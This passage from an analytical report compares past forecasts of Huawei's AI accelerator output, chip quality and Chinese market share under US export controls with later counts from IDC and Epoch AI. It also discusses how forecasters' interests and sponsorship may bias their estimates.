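| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | sell research, favour controls | 805,000 | 800,000 | 101% |
| 2025 | McGuire, median case | December 2025 | defends the controls | 400,000 | 800,000 | 50% |
| 2025 | McGuire, high case | December 2025 | defends the controls | 800,000 | 800,000 | 100% |
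| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | sell research, favour controls | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | 1.5 million | 17–20% |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, in The Japan Times | September 2025 | unknown | up to 1.6 million dies | 3 million dies | 53% |
| 2026 | McGuire, median case | December 2025 | defends the controls | 1 million | 1.5 million | 67% |
| 2026 | McGuire, high case | December 2025 | defends the controls | 2 million | 1.5 million | 133% |
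| 2026 | White House officials, in the House Select Committee on China's letter | December 2025 | were weighing H200 sales | "a few million" 910Cs | 1.5 million Ascends, including 430,000 910Cs | about 200%, if they meant three million |

The errors mostly match the forecasters' interests. Supporters of the controls gave central estimates that were about right or too low, while the officials' figure that helped to justify selling H200s was too high. But a forecaster's interests don't predict the size of the error. Patel and colleagues argued for tighter controls in the same article that put Huawei's 2025 output at four times Kessler's figure. Their forecast for 2026 was then the lowest in the table.

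The forecasters' omissions better explain the size of their errors. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would have only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and Kessler may have counted only chips made from new Chinese dies. The White House officials seem to have made the opposite mistake by ignoring the memory shortage. Their estimate of "a few million" would have been reasonable if there had been enough memory. However, a forecaster may overlook something because leaving it out gives a more welcome answer.

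Despite his low figure, Kessler told Congress not to have "a false sense of security" and said that China was "catching up quickly", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

McGuire's range for 2025 was too narrow. He called the assumptions behind his high case of 800,000 chips "very aggressive", but Epoch AI's later central estimate matched it. His range for 2026 looks better, because Epoch AI's figure is halfway between his low and high cases.

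IDC has since counted Huawei's shipments in China for the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators, up from 300,000-odd a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). That is about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the whole year. In the second half, Huawei would have to ship:

- 428,000 to reach McGuire's median case
- 928,000 to reach Epoch AI's estimate
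- 2.4 million to reach three million

The second half will probably be stronger, because Huawei planned to begin full-scale shipments of its 950PR only then, according to RTHK (2026). If the first half accounts for the same share of the year's total as in 2025, that total will be roughly 1.2–1.5 million, so three million looks unattainable.

The mix of chips may still differ from Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI expected only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year, but Huawei shipped 572,000 chips before the 950PR was due in volume. Huawei may have finished some of these chips in 2025, or it may have had more foreign memory left than Epoch AI assumed.

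Some forecasts overestimated the quality of Huawei's chips. In April 2025 the company reportedly hoped that a new chip, the Ascend 910D, would beat Nvidia's H100 (Lim, 2025, *China's Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia's turf*). The Ascend 950, which followed the 910C on Huawei's roadmap, has half the H100's 8-bit speed.

Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth "as soon as the next generation of devices" if they kept improving as quickly. (They also warned that controls on HBM might prevent this.) Their own growth rates, 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others, imply a much longer wait. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C:

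years to parity = ln 2.5 ÷ ln (1.24 ÷ 1.13) = about 10

Huawei's next generation reached 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's Rubin has 22 TB/s. Two Epoch AI researchers had been too optimistic about Huawei's chips, but they also underestimated its output in the same article, so a simple bias against Huawei would not explain both errors.

### What a fourfold error changes

McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would give Huawei about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. The lower counts can be scaled from that:

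- 200,000 chips: 5% × 200,000 ÷ 800,000 = 1.25%
- 400,000 chips: 5% × 400,000 ÷ 800,000 = 2.5%
- 800,000 chips: 5%

Quadrupling Huawei's output adds less than four percentage points, because Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, most of them much faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's lead shrinks from 80-fold to 20-fold, but it is still far ahead.

The same error matters much more for judging whether Huawei can replace Nvidia in China. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025. Kessler's figure of 200,000 would have given Huawei 5% of that market, but it shipped 812,000, or 20%. An official who relied on the lower figure would have badly underestimated Huawei's ability to compete for Chinese customers.

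### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

Early arguments about the controls were often about whether SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found one in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the country-wide controls began. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a House committee that September that the United States had no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale.

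By late 2026 that doubt was out of date. Epoch AI says SMIC's best 7-nanometre process is in mass production. But people who took the phone as proof that SMIC had caught up were also wrong. Blablová and Rahman reported yields below 50% at SMIC in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation.

Forecasts about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography are harder to score. ASML's Peter Wennink predicted in 2023 that China would eventually build its own machines, and his successor, Christophe Fouquet, later put the lag at 10 to 15 years. In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* judged that China was "almost certainly" trying to develop EUV tools by alternative methods. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people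 close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

As of late 2026, no Chinese factory is known to make chips in volume with a Chinese EUV machine, and Epoch AI doesn't expect one to do so until after 2030. Wennink was right that China would try. Fouquet's estimate can't be confirmed until the mid-2030s, but a production machine in 2030 would suggest it was too long.

Nvidia mainly warned that Chinese companies would take the sales it lost. Huang told the Financial Times in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Nvidia's share of the cards shipped in China fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

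How much of Nvidia's lost sales Huawei has replaced depends on whether we count chips, arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in that half-year, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year before. Huawei's sales rose by between 170,000 and 270,000, a third to a half of Nvidia's loss. If the missing Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, which are slow at arithmetic, Huawei's extra chips probably replaced all of the lost arithmetic speed. But each H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so Huawei's chips would have replaced at most about 40% of the lost bandwidth.

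Huang's warning was therefore largely right about market share but less accurate about the most demanding work. Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July 2026, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Beijing's policies also contributed to the change in market share, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

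Huawei's Eric Xu went further and said that Ascends were already outselling Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But IDC's count for the first half puts Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 chips. Xu could still be right about revenue or about later months, and Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

### Analysts who sell to investors and the chip industry

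Commercial analysts have a reason to be accurate, because their customers may lose money if the numbers are wrong. But surprising claims attract subscribers, and a research firm may depend on the companies it measures for both data and income.

SemiAnalysis gave one of the best counts for 2025 and recognised early that memory was the constraint, but its forecasts for 2026 were worse. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia and AMD would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the stocks of foreign HBM ran out. Huawei used up much of its stock in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 it still shipped nearly as many chips in China as Nvidia did. Patel and colleagues were also too optimistic about Chinese memory, writing that CXMT could likely make HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM, in 2026. As of late November, no Chinese company was reported to be making any HBM in volume.

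IDC sells market data, largely to technology companies, and counts chips after they ship. But its Nvidia figures are so high that they seem to include chips other analysts leave out. IDC reports that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, which would be almost half of the 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia sold worldwide. Its figure of 678,000 cards for early 2026 is just as puzzling, because hardly any H200s had reached China by July. IDC didn't say which products it included, but it may count smuggled cards or weaker ones that need no export licence.

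If IDC counts Huawei's chips just as broadly, some of the 812,000 may also be weaker cards. The close match with Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 would then be partly luck, and Kessler's error would be smaller than it looks.

The broker Bernstein and the bank Morgan Stanley write mainly for investors. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have about 8% of the Chinese market in 2026 and Huawei 50%, far from IDC's figures of 34% and 28% for the first half. Both could be right if Bernstein measures revenue and Nvidia sold a large number of cheap cards. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Chinese companies would supply 82% of China's AI chips by 2027. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an even higher forecast. Chinese companies passed half of the market by mid-2026, so the direction was right, but their share is still far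 below these forecasts.

TechInsights has the strongest record on the points it can check. It sells its findings to chipmakers and patent lawyers, among others, and a rival laboratory can repeat its work on the same chip. It found SMIC's 7-nanometre chip and the foreign parts in Huawei's 910C through teardowns, but these can't settle the dispute over how many chips Huawei made.

### Research on sponsored studies

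In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Yet standard checks of study methods, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, didn't show that the manufacturers' studies were worse.

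Huawei got a favorable result for its Atlas 350 by comparing it with the slow H20. Even a well-run test can make a product look good if the alternative is weak.

In a 1998 study, Lin and McNichols found that financial analysts whose banks had helped a company sell shares gave it better recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. This may be because companies soon publish their actual earnings, which exposes any error. By that logic, forecasts of who will dominate the chip market in 2030 deserve more suspicion than counts of the current year's output. But Huawei doesn't publish its output, so errors in those counts can also go uncorrected for a long time.

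Readers can't use these findings to correct an estimate. The Cochrane figures describe how often sponsored studies come out favourably, not how far any one result is from the truth. In June 2025, a reader who knew that Kessler's department ran the controls could have suspected that 200,000 was too low, but had no grounds for multiplying it by four. A reader who raised SemiAnalysis's 805,000 because its authors favoured the controls would have made a good estimate less accurate.

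Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on security threats, compares American views of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. American leaders long had inaccurate data on Soviet missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had given them reliable figures.
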